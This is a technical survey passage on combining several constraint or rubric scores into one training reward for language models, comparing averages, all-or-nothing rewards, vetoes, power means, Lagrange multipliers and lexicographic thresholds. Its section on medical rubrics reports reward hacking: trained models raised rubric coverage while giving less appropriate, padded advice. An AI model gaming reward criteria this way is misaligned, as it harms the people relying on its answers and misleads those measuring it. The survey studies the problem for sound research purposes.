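Researchers use two measures for prompts with several checkable constraints. One is the share of constraints that a response meets, averaged over prompts. The other, *strict success*, measures joint satisfaction as the share of prompts whose response meets every constraint. *MDP-GRPO* calls them the soft and hard success rates, while *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) calls them the constraint satisfaction rate and the all-or-nothing metric.

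The table gives both measures before and after GRPO training on an averaged reward. The first three rows come from *Instructions are all you need*, in which Ren, He and colleagues (2025) trained Distill-Qwen, a 7-billion-parameter model. The last row comes from *MDP-GRPO* and shows results for Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model, on that paper's own test prompts.

| Test | Share met: before | Share met: after | Strict success: before | Strict success: after |
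|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 70.7% | 80.5% | 61.7% | 71.7% |
| FollowBench | 64.0% | 70.7% | 41.7% | 49.1% |
| CFBench | 73.1% | 78.8% | 36.0% | 42.0% |
| *MDP-GRPO* test set | 54.8% | 68.4% | 18.8% | 29.0% |

On CFBench, the trained model met almost four in five constraints on average, but it met every constraint on only 42% of prompts. The earlier calculations predicted this kind of gap between the two measures.

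However, strict success rose in every row, and in the first three it rose slightly more than the share of constraints met. Training on the average therefore did not raise that share by reducing the number of answers that met every constraint. Ren and colleagues also used a curriculum of up to five versions of an instruction, the first with one constraint, the second with two, and so on. Without it, strict success was 4.0 points lower on IFEval, 2.0 on CFBench and 3.6 on FollowBench, so some of the gain came from the curriculum.

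### The same average with a different algorithm

*MDP-GRPO* shows the effect of adding more constraints. Each of its 3,000 training prompts has one to six constraints, such as a length limit or a list of forbidden words, and the reward is the fraction met. The researchers excluded contradictory combinations, so a response that meets every constraint should usually exist.

Strict success fell as the number of constraints grew. The untrained model was already below 10% at four constraints. At five, GRPO reached about 12% and a stabilised variant about 20%. If the constraints were independent, a model that met each of the five 68.4% of the time (Gemma's overall rate after GRPO) would fully satisfy 15% of prompts. GRPO's 12% is therefore roughly what one would expect without any special conflict between constraints.

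The variant makes two changes to the advantage. The first deals with groups in which every response meets the same number of constraints, from which GRPO learns nothing. The variant mixes in a second signal that doesn't depend on the group:

δ = 2√C · (r − 0.5)

where C is the number of constraints and r is the fraction met. If all eight responses to a five-constraint prompt meet only one constraint, δ is −1.34 for each, and training makes them all less probable. If they all meet four, δ is +1.34. That is a mixed blessing, because it reinforces eight near-misses along with whatever mistake they contain.

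The second change keeps both shaped signals between −2 and 1.25 and penalizes bad results more heavily than it rewards good ones.

Neither change alters the reward. Two responses in the same group that meet the same number of constraints still get the same advantage, regardless of which ones they fail. The improvement from 12% to 20% therefore can't come from abandoning the average. At least that part of the shortfall under GRPO came from the training algorithm.

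The size of that part is uncertain. The test set has 500 prompts, so if about 100 of them have five constraints, the difference is eight prompts. Across all test prompts, the variant raised strict success from 29.0% to 33.4% for Gemma, but only from 24.8% to 25.4% for Llama, a 3-billion-parameter model. The full method, which adds more varied sampling and a modified KL penalty, did slightly worse than this variant on both models.

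Some failures probably come mostly from limits in what the model can do, rather than from the average or the algorithm. A reward can only reinforce responses the model can produce. Training brought the models close to perfect on some mechanical constraints, such as punctuation and length, but helped much less with constraints that depend on knowledge, such as writing in a particular language.

### All-or-nothing rewards compared with averages

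*MDP-GRPO* reports no run with an all-or-nothing reward, so it can't show whether one would have done better. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Replay Failures as Successes*. They describe a choice between an all-or-nothing reward, which is sparse, and the fraction of constraints satisfied, which is ambiguous because responses with different failures can get the same score.

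They trained three models with each reward on 16,000 prompts, most with more than five constraints. They also tried a method of their own that uses only all-or-nothing rewards but creates more successes. It works as follows:

1. The model writes six responses to an instruction, and each earns 1 if it meets every constraint and 0 otherwise.
2. The method selects two failed responses. Early in training it favours varied responses, and later those that meet more constraints.
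3. It removes the unmet constraints from the instruction, so that each selected response fully satisfies its rewritten version.
4. The model trains on the original responses and on the two rewritten successes.

Suppose an instruction asks for three paragraphs, the word "therefore" and no commas, and a response meets the first two constraints but contains commas. The method deletes the rule about commas and rewards the response as a correct answer to the shorter instruction. The response still receives no reward under the original instruction.

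The table gives strict success averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | All-or-nothing | Fraction met | All-or-nothing with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 41.8% | 50.7% | 51.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 52.5% | 57.5% | 58.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 61.2% | 65.9% | 66.6% | 69.0% |

Rewarding the fraction of constraints met led to higher strict success than the all-or-nothing reward in 17 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark, even though the all-or-nothing reward measures strict success directly. The average lead was less than one percentage point for each model. In these experiments, the ambiguity of the fractional reward did slightly less harm than the sparsity of the all-or-nothing reward. Rewriting improved results more than switching between the two rewards did, which suggests that finding enough successes to learn from mattered more than how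 the scores were combined.

A second comparison had the opposite result. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model, on prompts that each had a checklist of criteria. The model scored 58.1 when trained with the all-or-nothing reward, 53.6 when rewarded for the fraction of criteria met, and 55.7 with a hybrid of the two.

One explanation is that a stronger model meets every constraint more often, so an all-or-nothing reward gives it more to learn from. This is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues' results don't directly support it. Their three models differed widely in initial ability, and the fractional reward's advantage was no smaller for the stronger ones. The two studies also used different prompts and checked responses differently. Zhang and colleagues could check many of their constraints with rules, whereas He and colleagues trained a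 language model to judge whether a response met each criterion.

At a larger scale, *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's training of an open model with 106 billion parameters. In the instruction-following stage, a response earned a reward only if it met every condition. Strict success rose from 63.8% to 77.8% on the IFBench benchmark and from 45.5% to 62.9% on the benchmark introduced in *AdvancedIF*. The paper reports no run with a fractional reward for this stage, so these gains show that an all-or-nothing reward can work, but not that it works better than a fractional one.

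Sparsity was less of a problem for this model because it was already fairly good at the task and the researchers filtered the prompts. They removed those that the model satisfied more than 80% of the time, and those that a teacher model couldn't satisfy in four attempts. The model then wrote 16 responses to each remaining prompt. A group of 16 has an 81% chance of containing at least one complete success if each response has a 10% chance of being one.

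The choice of conditions also mattered. Chang and colleagues included only conditions that a response must satisfy. When they added optional ones, bringing the total to about ten per prompt, the model learned to write long, redundant responses aimed at covering them all. With necessary conditions only, the final responses became shorter. They report this as an observation from training, without figures for the run with optional conditions, but research on longer checklists has found a similar pattern.

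### Checklists scored by a judge

For many tasks, such as giving medical advice, no program can check an answer. Researchers therefore write a checklist, or *rubric*, for each prompt and ask a second language model to judge which criteria the response meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) considers two ways to turn the judge's verdicts into a reward. *Explicit aggregation* scores each criterion separately and takes a weighted sum. *Implicit aggregation* shows the judge the whole checklist and asks for one score.

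A common form of the weighted sum, as given in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is

reward = (weights of desired properties present + weights of undesired properties absent) / total weight

The weights need not be equal, but as with a plain average, enough satisfied criteria can make up for a failed one.

There is good evidence that such sums can work. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025), the summed reward led to better results on a test of general knowledge and reasoning than either a reward of 0 or 1 for the final answer, which was too sparse, or a single graded score from a judge, which was too noisy. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that merging its rewards into one number, instead of computing their advantages separately, lowered average accuracy only from 72.53% to 72.06%. Leaving out a normalisation step had a far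 larger effect, lowering it to 56.76%.

The exact weights may not matter much either. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, compared weights that a judge chose for each task with one fixed set for all tasks. With the fixed weights, safety scores were 0.1 to 3.0 points higher across three models, and usefulness changed by at most one point.

But criteria with equal weights can still have unequal effects on a summed reward. Suppose a judge scores two equally weighted criteria between 0 and 1. For the first, it gives 0.9 when a response meets the criterion and 0.1 when it doesn't. For the second, it gives 0.6 and 0.5. Meeting the first criterion then adds eight times as much reward as meeting the second, even though the judge is right about both. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) identifies this as a general problem with rubrics. Other constraint scores had the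 same problem of scale.

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) found another imbalance in the rubrics it studied, which give most of their weight to what a response should contain and little to what it should avoid. Training on these rubrics raised the share of desired content by 15.0 points, but the share of criteria about undesired content that the model met fell by 3.2 points.

### When higher scores mean worse answers

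The most detailed evidence against summed rubrics comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical advice. It scored models on two measures. *Coverage* is the score on the detailed rubric for each case, the kind of score models are trained to raise. *Appropriateness* is the score on a smaller set of criteria that practising physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. One criterion is whether the response makes an urgent referral clear instead of burying it in text.

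Training a 4-billion-parameter model on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed, to see what it encouraged. They compared the usual sum with a version that grouped the same criteria and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. The third column shows their method, ProRubric, which also rewrites each group and adds a condition that makes the group fail, such as delaying urgent care.

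| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning changed each reward by about one point, so differences of that size mean little. The weighted sum gave a clear bonus for naming an item and almost no penalty for deleting the key advice, so a model could raise its reward by doing both.

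Grouping changes which criteria are worth improving. Suppose a group has three independent criteria of equal weight, which the model meets 20%, 90% and 90% of the time. If the reward is a sum, a small increase in any pass rate gains one third of the group's weight per unit of increase. If the model gets credit only when it meets all three, the gain is proportional to the product of the other two pass rates. This product is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the hard criterion and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for each easy one, so the reward now favours improving the criterion that the model usually fails.

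Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Because the criteria and the training algorithm stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the sum caused some of the harm. Asking the judge for one score on the whole list recovered slightly more, nearly 40%, so strict grouping isn't the only way to reduce the loss. ProRubric improved on the sum in both measures, reaching 36.8 for appropriateness and 35.0 for coverage, but its appropriateness was still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

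*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tested other explanations. The trained model's answers were four times as long as before, but shortening them by 42% did not change their appropriateness. A stronger KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was so strong that the model stopped learning.

When two judges compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model for medicine but the trained one for creative writing and general dialogue. They disagreed about science. Summing may be more harmful in medicine because one decision can determine whether the whole answer is acceptable. A language model scored the answers against the physicians' criteria, so the results don't show how clinicians would have rated them.

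These findings make an earlier result in favour of long checklists harder to interpret. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a model trained on all the criteria scored 37.2% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, while one trained on only the essential criteria scored 34.9%. The 2.3-point difference seems to contradict the advice in *Rufus-Air* to leave out optional conditions, but it doesn't settle whether the extra criteria improved the model's answers. HealthBench's detailed rubrics supplied the coverage measure, and a model can gain coverage while its answers become less appropriate.

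Keeping the scores apart until later in training can also reduce compensation. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which deals with questions about images, standardises each desired criterion separately. Where possible, the judge also quotes the sentence that earned the credit, and the algorithm uses that sentence to decide which part of the response to reinforce. This addresses the earlier problem of GRPO giving a good opening and a bad ending the same advantage.

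### Safety as a veto

A *veto* is a rule that no other score can override. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) used one in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* to train a language model to talk with people who have dementia. The model practised with a simulated patient. Five scores measured its performance: progress on the care task, respect for the patient, the patient's state at the end, and the changes in distress and in resistance after each turn.

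The researchers kept the sixth signal, safety, separate. A judge marked a conversation as a violation if, for example, the model endorsed something dangerous or coerced the patient while the situation escalated. In a plain average of all six signals, high performance scores could have offset a violation.

The veto works on the advantage:

A = performance advantage, if the conversation is safe
A = −λ, if it is not

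A violation therefore cancels any credit for good performance. Song and colleagues claim that an unsafe conversation always has a lower advantage than a safe one in the same group, but this is guaranteed only if λ is greater than 5. They replace each performance score with its rank within the group, scaled from −1 to 1, and add up the five ranks, so a safe conversation could have an advantage as low as −5.

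They tested the models on 200 new scenarios. GDPO, which standardises each score separately, was the starting point for their own method.

| Training | Care quality (0 to 1) | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 22.4% |
| GRPO | 0.67 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| Full method without veto | 0.82 | 6.8% |
| Full method with veto | 0.82 | 2.1% |

Adding the veto to GDPO cut violations by almost two thirds, with a small loss of quality. In the full method, which uses ranks and rewards individual turns, the veto cut violations by more than two thirds with no loss in average quality. The other parts of the method improved care quality but hardly changed the number of violations. Training on a combined reward with GRPO also made the model safer, but by less. Its violation rate was 11.5%, about half the untrained model's.

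This result supports vetoes over averages only if the other models were also trained on safety. If they weren't, it would only show that training on safety helps. Song and colleagues say that GRPO combined all the reward channels into one number, which suggests that safety was among them. The veto also reduced violations without eliminating them, because it changes what the model learns but doesn't block unsafe replies.

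### Rewards that favour a crash

Driving has the same problem, and it is even clearer which constraint matters most. Suppose a drive has four equally weighted constraints: arrive on time, brake gently, stay in the lane and avoid collisions. One car hits a cyclist but meets the other three, so it scores 0.75. Another brakes hard to avoid the cyclist and arrives late, so it scores 0.50. The average therefore ranks the drive with the collision higher. A perfect drive would score 1, but that may have been impossible once the cyclist suddenly appeared.

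In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight simple checks for design errors, applied them to published rewards for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of those rewards. A useful check on any such reward is to compare how it scores a crash, a successful trip and a car that never moves. Most people would rank success first and the crash last, and a designer can test whether the reward gives the same ranking without training a policy.

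The following invented reward passes that test but still encourages reckless driving. A car earns 1 point for every 10 metres of progress and loses 100 points in a crash, which ends the trip. A complete trip of 5 kilometres is worth 500 points, a parked car gets 0 and a car that crashes immediately gets −100. The order is right. But consider a policy that completes one trip in five and crashes at the start of the other four. Its expected reward is

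0.2 × 500 − 0.8 × 100 = 20

so the reward prefers this policy to leaving the car parked. If the crash happens after 3 kilometres instead, even the ranking of single trips fails. The car has then earned 300 points and lost 100, which leaves it with 200, more than a car that stops safely after 1 kilometre and gets 100.

Progress has no cap in this reward, so a long enough drive can outweigh any fixed penalty. Penalties that build up over time cause a related problem. Suppose a car loses 1 point for every second of delay and 100 points for a crash. It loses 180 points if it waits three minutes behind a broken-down lorry, but only 100 if it crashes immediately, because the crash ends the trip and stops the delay penalty.

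A larger crash penalty helps, but it may have to be enormous. Suppose the designer wants a parked car to score higher on average than any policy that crashes at the start of more than one trip in 100,000. If a complete trip earns 500 points, the penalty would have to be about 50 million points. Such a reward sets the right priority but is hard to learn from. Most groups of sampled drives would contain no crash, so the penalty would have no effect on their advantages. In a group with one crash, the penalty would make the standard deviation so large that GRPO would give all the other drives almost the same advantage, however good or bad the driving was.

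The checks of Knox and colleagues examine how a reward is designed, so they can show what the reward would favour but not how often a trained car would crash. The later *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, concludes that researchers still pay too little attention to reward design and that combining conflicting objectives remains difficult. It adds that good driving depends on the region, the weather and the surroundings, so weights that suit a dry motorway may not suit an icy city street.

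## What can replace the plain average, and at what cost?

A designer can replace the average with a formula that gives low scores more influence, keep the sum but adjust its weights during training, or change what counts as the best result. Each option fixes a particular fault of the average but gives up something, often partial credit or stability. None of them helps if the policy never produces an output worth reinforcing.

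### Formulas that give low scores more influence

The arithmetic mean belongs to a family of formulas called *power means*. For positive scores C_1 to C_k, the power mean with exponent p is

M_p = ((1/k) Σ C_i^p)^(1/p)

The power mean of k scores, with exponent p, is the arithmetic mean when p = 1. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the k-th root of the product of the scores. As p falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the minimum. Lowering p makes the result depend more on the lowest scores.

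The *soft minimum*, also called log-sum-exp, moves between the same two extremes in a different way:

−(1/s) log((1/k) Σ exp(−s C_i))

The sharpness s is a positive number. A small s gives almost the arithmetic mean and a large s almost the minimum. Unlike the geometric mean, the soft minimum also works with negative scores, so *C-MORAL* uses it to combine scores that it has standardised separately. (Its version leaves out the factor 1/k, which shifts every output's reward by the same amount.)

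The table applies these formulas to outputs A and B from earlier, with a pass mark of 0.5 on each constraint. A scores 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.15, and B scores 0.70 on all four. The last two columns show how fast A's reward rises when one of its scores improves slightly.

| Formula | A | B | Rate for a score of 0.95 | Rate for the score of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
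| Geometric mean | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Soft minimum, s = 10 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.0003 | 0.999 |
| Minimum | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0 | 1 |

Every formula except the arithmetic mean ranks B first, and B is the only acceptable output. A mild change to the mean is enough in this example, since any power mean with an exponent below about 0.6 also ranks B first.

*C-MORAL* justifies the geometric mean as a continuous approximation of the minimum, but the approximation is loose. A's geometric mean is much closer to its arithmetic mean than to its minimum, and good scores can still make up for a failed one. An output with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.3 fails a constraint, but its geometric mean is 0.74, which is higher than B's. The approximation gets worse with more constraints. An output with 20 scores of 1 and one of 0.15 has a geometric mean of 0.91, which is higher than that of an output that scores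 0.90 on all 21.

Maximizing the geometric mean can also fail to select a compromise on a concave front. If the available outputs score (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.29, 0.29), their geometric means are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.29, so maximizing the geometric mean selects one of the extremes, while maximizing the minimum score selects the compromise, (0.29, 0.29).

The soft minimum can come arbitrarily close to the strict minimum, but only if s is large enough. *C-MORAL* states in its appendix that the soft minimum forces the model to penalise only the weakest property, yet its training formula uses s = 1. If a molecule's standardised scores are 1, 1, 1 and −1, the weakest property then has 71% of the influence and the other three share the rest. Sharing the influence may be an advantage, because the strict minimum also has drawbacks.

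### The cost of strictness

If each constraint is scored 0 or 1, the geometric mean and the minimum both give a reward of 1 when every constraint is met and 0 otherwise. An output that meets 20 of 21 constraints gets 0, and so does one that meets none. Replacing the average with either formula therefore brings back the sparse reward that averaging avoids, unless the scores are graded.

Setting a floor on each constraint's score, so that a failure scores 0.01 instead of 0, restores some of the signal. With 21 constraints, the geometric mean is then 1 for an output that meets them all, 0.80 for one that fails a single constraint, and 0.01 for one that fails everything. It ranks outputs by the number of constraints met, just as the average does, but meeting the last constraint adds about 0.20 instead of 0.05. With a KL penalty of strength 0.05, the ratio between the probability of an output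 that meets every constraint and that of an output that misses one is about 51 times what it is under the reference model, compared with 2.6 times for the average. However, the signal is weak early on, because going from no constraints met to one adds only 0.002. A lower floor increases the reward for meeting the last constraint but weakens the early signal further.

The minimum has a different weakness, because it depends on only the lowest score. Scores of (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) give the same reward, so a policy that has improved on three constraints earns no extra reward until it improves on the fourth.

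If the lowest score comes from an unreliable scorer, taking the minimum also passes that scorer's full error into the reward. Suppose 20 constraints all have a true score of 0.8. Nineteen scorers are exact, and the twentieth makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. Averaging divides those errors by 20, so the reward has a standard deviation of 0.015. With the minimum, the unreliable scorer sets the reward whenever its score is too low, which is half the time, and the reward's standard deviation is about 0.175. Benhenda blamed the discriminator when his attempt to train on the minimum failed, and this may have been the same problem.

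A stricter formula can also fail because the algorithm can't follow it. Uehara, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Guided Iterative Refinement in Diffusion Models at Test-Time*, wanted DNA sequences that are highly active in one type of human cell and have low activity in two others. They steered a pretrained model while it generated sequences, without retraining it. With one limit c on an unwanted activity r_2, they describe two possible rewards:

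r_1 · (1 if r_2 < c, otherwise 0)
r_1 + log(max(c − r_2, c_1))

The first multiplies the wanted activity r_1 by a pass/fail score. The second is a *log barrier*, a penalty that grows steeply as r_2 approaches the limit. The small constant c_1 keeps the penalty finite, so slight and large violations receive the same penalty.

Uehara and colleagues report that outputs often break the constraints under either reward. They attribute this to the steering algorithm rather than to the zeros in the first reward. The algorithm has to predict the final reward from a half-finished sequence, and its predictions are inaccurate early in generation. Their remedy was to start from sequences that already met the constraints, then repeatedly erase and regenerate a small part. For liver cells, the median reward was 7.9 with this refinement and 2.3 with the best method that generated each sequence in one pass.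 A genetic algorithm that also started from acceptable sequences reached only 2.3, so a good starting point wasn't enough. All methods in the experiments used the log barrier, so the improvement came from the search rather than the reward formula.

### Making a sum behave like a logical "and"

Another option is to keep the sum but transform each score first. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They considered rewards from models trained on human comparisons, one model for each property, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. In such a model, the difference between two outputs' rewards gives the probability that a person prefers the first:

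σ(r(y) − r_ref), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here r_ref is the reward of a reference output, which serves as the pass mark. The transformed reward is the logarithm of this probability. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so if the judgements are independent, the sum over all properties is

Σ log σ(r_i(y) − r_i,ref) = log P(y beats the reference on every property)

The transformed sum thus acts like a logical "and". Suppose one answer exceeds the reference by 3 on two properties and falls short by 2 on the third, while another exceeds it by 1 on all three. The raw sums are 4 and 3, so plain addition ranks the unbalanced answer higher. The probabilities of beating the reference on every property are 0.11 and 0.39, so the balanced answer ranks higher under the transformed sum.

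The transformation works because it limits the credit for rewards far above the reference. The slope of log σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), which is 0.05 when an answer's reward is 3 above the reference and 0.88 when it is 2 below. The transformed score never exceeds zero, so it is a smooth version of a capped score. Wang and colleagues report substantial improvements over untransformed rewards when training language models to be both helpful and harmless.

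This method is closely related to the geometric mean. *C-MORAL* also applies a sigmoid to the properties that need improvement before taking their geometric mean. The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, so given the same sigmoid scores, the two methods rank outputs identically and differ only in the size of the gaps between the outputs' scores.

They also have the same limitations. A large surplus can still outweigh a small failure, because the "and" is a matter of degree. An answer with margins of 3, 3 and −0.1 narrowly fails on the third property but has a probability of 0.43, while an answer exactly at the reference on all three has a probability of only 0.125. The transformed score also has no lower limit, so a reward model that wrongly gives a very low score can decide the result.

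### Weights that respond to violations

Instead of changing the formula, a designer can let the weights depend on how well the policy is doing. The standard way to do this is with *Lagrange multipliers*. Suppose the policy should stay close to the reference model while meeting constraint i in at least a share c_i of its outputs. If p_i is the current share, the problem is

minimise KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to p_i ≥ c_i for every i

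The method gives each constraint a multiplier λ_i, which is zero or positive, and forms the Lagrangian

L = −KL(π ‖ π_ref) + Σ λ_i (p_i − c_i)

The policy tries to make L as large as possible, while the multipliers move to make it as small as possible. If a constraint is violated, p_i − c_i is negative, so raising λ_i lowers L. If the constraint has room to spare, lowering λ_i lowers L. The slope of L with respect to λ_i is p_i − c_i, and a step of size η downhill gives the update

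λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + η(c_i − p_i))

A multiplier therefore rises for as long as its constraint is violated and then falls or stays put.

For given multipliers, the terms λ_i c_i are constants, so the policy simply maximises a weighted sum of its pass rates minus the KL penalty. The equal-weight average is the special case in which all the multipliers are equal and never change. Dividing its objective by the penalty's strength β shows that every multiplier is

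λ = 1/(kβ)

With 20 constraints and β = 0.05, that equals 1. Choosing equal weights fixes the multipliers before anyone knows which constraints will be hard to satisfy.

When constraints are independent, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of meeting constraint i by e^(λ_i). Suppose the reference model meets one constraint 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, and the target for both is 90%. The table shows three updates to the multipliers λ_i with a step size of 4, starting with both at 1 and assuming that training finds the best policy between updates.

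| Update | Easy constraint: multiplier | Easy constraint: pass rate | Hard constraint: multiplier | Hard constraint: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 91.6% | 1.00 | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.94 | 91.1% | 2.98 | 83.1% |
| 2 | 0.89 | 90.7% | 3.26 | 86.6% |
| 3 | 0.86 | 90.5% | 3.39 | 88.1% |

At the first update, the hard constraint is 49.5 percentage points short of its target, so its multiplier rises by 4 × 0.495, or 1.98. The easy constraint is slightly above its target, so its multiplier falls a little. If the updates continue, the multipliers settle at about 0.81 and 3.58, and both pass rates settle at 90%.

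Equal multipliers could also have met both targets if they had been large enough. With both set to 3.58, the hard constraint would reach 90% and the easy one 99.3%, but the policy would move further from the reference model than the targets require. When constraints don't conflict, adaptive multipliers mainly avoid this extra movement and save the designer from guessing how large the weights should be.

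Clause weighting in satisfiability works on the same principle, but it responds to failures in a single assignment. The multipliers here respond to pass rates over many outputs, so they don't guarantee that any one output meets every constraint. If 21 independent constraints each reach 90%, only 11% of outputs meet them all. The designer can set much higher targets or make joint satisfaction the constraint, but the second option brings back the sparse signal. No finite multiplier can reach a target of exactly 100% unless the reference model already meets it.

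### Oscillation and impossible constraints

The step size has to suit the problem. With a step size of 40 instead of 4, the first update would raise the hard constraint's multiplier to 20.8 and its pass rate to almost 100%. The multiplier would then fall by about 4 per update, because the pass rate could never be more than 10 points above its target. Five updates later the pass rate would be down to 66%, and the next update would raise the multiplier back to 11.5.

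Real training can oscillate even with a moderate step size, because the policy takes time to respond. The multiplier keeps rising while the policy learns to meet a constraint, so it may be much too large by the time the pass rate reaches its target. Updating the multipliers more slowly than the policy reduces this problem but leaves constraints unmet for longer.

Impossible targets are a more serious problem because they make the multipliers grow without limit. Suppose two constraints are mutually exclusive and each has a target of 90%. Their pass rates add up to at most 100%, so their shortfalls add up to at least 80 percentage points. With a step size of 4, the sum of the two multipliers rises by at least 3.2 at every update. The multipliers eventually outweigh the KL penalty and any constraint with an ordinary multiplier.

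A cap on the multipliers prevents this, but a multiplier that reaches its cap acts as a fixed weight. A multiplier that keeps rising is at least a visible sign that something is wrong, unlike a stalled average. It doesn't show that the constraint is unachievable, because the multiplier also keeps rising if the constraint is achievable but no sampled output meets it. In GRPO, such a constraint contributes nothing to the advantages, however large its multiplier becomes.

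### Adjusting the multipliers during generation

Multipliers can also change while a model generates a single output, without any training. Tomasi, Moor and colleagues (2026) did this with masked diffusion models in *Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion*. Such a model starts with a sequence of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in any order. It can't change a token once it has filled it in.

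Each token j has a known contribution b_j towards the constraint, such as 1 for a word about the ocean and 0 for any other word. At every step, the method changes the model's probability p(j) to

new probability of j ∝ p(j) · exp(λ b_j)

It then compares the total contribution so far with a proportional share of the target and updates the multiplier:

λ = λ_start · exp(−η · surplus)

Suppose a story of 256 tokens should contain 10 ocean words. After 128 tokens the proportional share is 5, so a story with 2 has a surplus of −3. With η = 0.5, the multiplier is then about 4.5 (e^1.5) times its starting value.

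Tomasi and colleagues compared this with a fixed bias, which adds the same amount for favoured tokens at every step and so acts as a multiplier set in advance. They generated 1,000 children's stories with each method. The last column shows how far word frequencies moved from the unconstrained model's.

| Method | Average number of ocean words | Stories with at least 10 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
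| No constraint | 0.3 | 0.5% | 0 |
| Fixed bias | 19.2 | 81.9% | 0.71 |
| Adjusted multiplier | 11.0 | 92.1% | 0.42 |

With the fixed bias, the average story had almost twice as many ocean words as required, yet nearly a fifth of the stories had too few. The adjusted multiplier favored ocean words more strongly only in the stories that were falling behind, so it met the constraint more often while changing the text less. This is the clearest evidence for adaptive weights here, although the comparison includes only one fixed-bias setting for stories.

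How the shortfall is measured matters as much as the fact that the multiplier adapts. Another version compared the running total with the full target of 10 from the start. With η = 1, the multiplier went straight to its upper limit. Every story passed, but the stories averaged 21.5 ocean words, so this version was little better than a large fixed bias.

Tomasi and colleagues also varied the target, but the pass rates they report can't be right as labelled. They report that 99.5% of stories met a target of 20 words, yet those stories averaged only 16.9 words. The figures make sense if they counted any story with at least 10 words as a pass, whatever the target. In that case, the method often missed the higher targets at the step size they used.

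In the molecule experiments, each molecule had to have a mass of at least 350 and at least eight nitrogen and oxygen atoms. The fixed bias acted on the sum of the two constraints' contributions, while the adaptive method had a separate multiplier for each constraint.

| Method | Valid molecules | Meet both constraints, share of all | Meet both constraints, share of valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 61.0% | 10.4% | 17% |
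| Fixed bias on the sum | 54.9% | 27.0% | 49% |
| Separate multipliers | 35.9% | 34.4% | 96% |

Almost every valid molecule from the adaptive method met both constraints, but the method produced far fewer valid molecules. Validity wasn't one of the constraints, so it depended only on the model's own tendency to produce valid molecules, which the multipliers overrode. The comparison also somewhat favours the adaptive method, because its figures are the best of 11 settings, while the table gives one setting for the fixed bias.

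Separate multipliers didn't remove the problem of scale either. A single atom's mass ranges from about 12 to 127, while its contribution to the atom count is 0 or 1. Tomasi and colleagues had to give each constraint its own step size and starting value to keep the mass from dominating.

A model's output can satisfy a listed constraint and still be poor. In a test on a larger language model, all the stories contained enough ocean words, but some just repeated the word "ocean". The model was already prone to repetition, and the bias made it worse. The method's theoretical guarantee bounds only the expected violation and assumes that the constraint is achievable, so any particular output may still fail.

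### Thresholds in order of priority

The remaining methods change the target of training. If some requirements matter more than others, the designer can rank them. In *thresholded lexicographic ordering*, as Dornheim describes it, every objective except the last has a minimum threshold. To compare two options:

1. Cap each score at its threshold.
2. Prefer the option with the higher capped score on the first objective.
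3. If they tie, compare the second objective, and so on.
4. If they tie on every threshold, prefer the one with the higher score on the last objective, which has no cap.

The name "lexicographic" comes from the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Suppose an answer needs a safety score of at least 0.9 and an accuracy score of at least 0.8, and should otherwise be as brief as possible.

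| Answer | Safety | Accuracy | Brevity | Average | Lexicographic rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 2 |
| Y | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Z | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 3 |

The average puts Z first and Y last. The lexicographic order puts Y first because it is the only answer that meets both thresholds, and Z last because it isn't safe enough. The safety veto of Song and colleagues is a simple lexicographic order, with safety first and everything else second.

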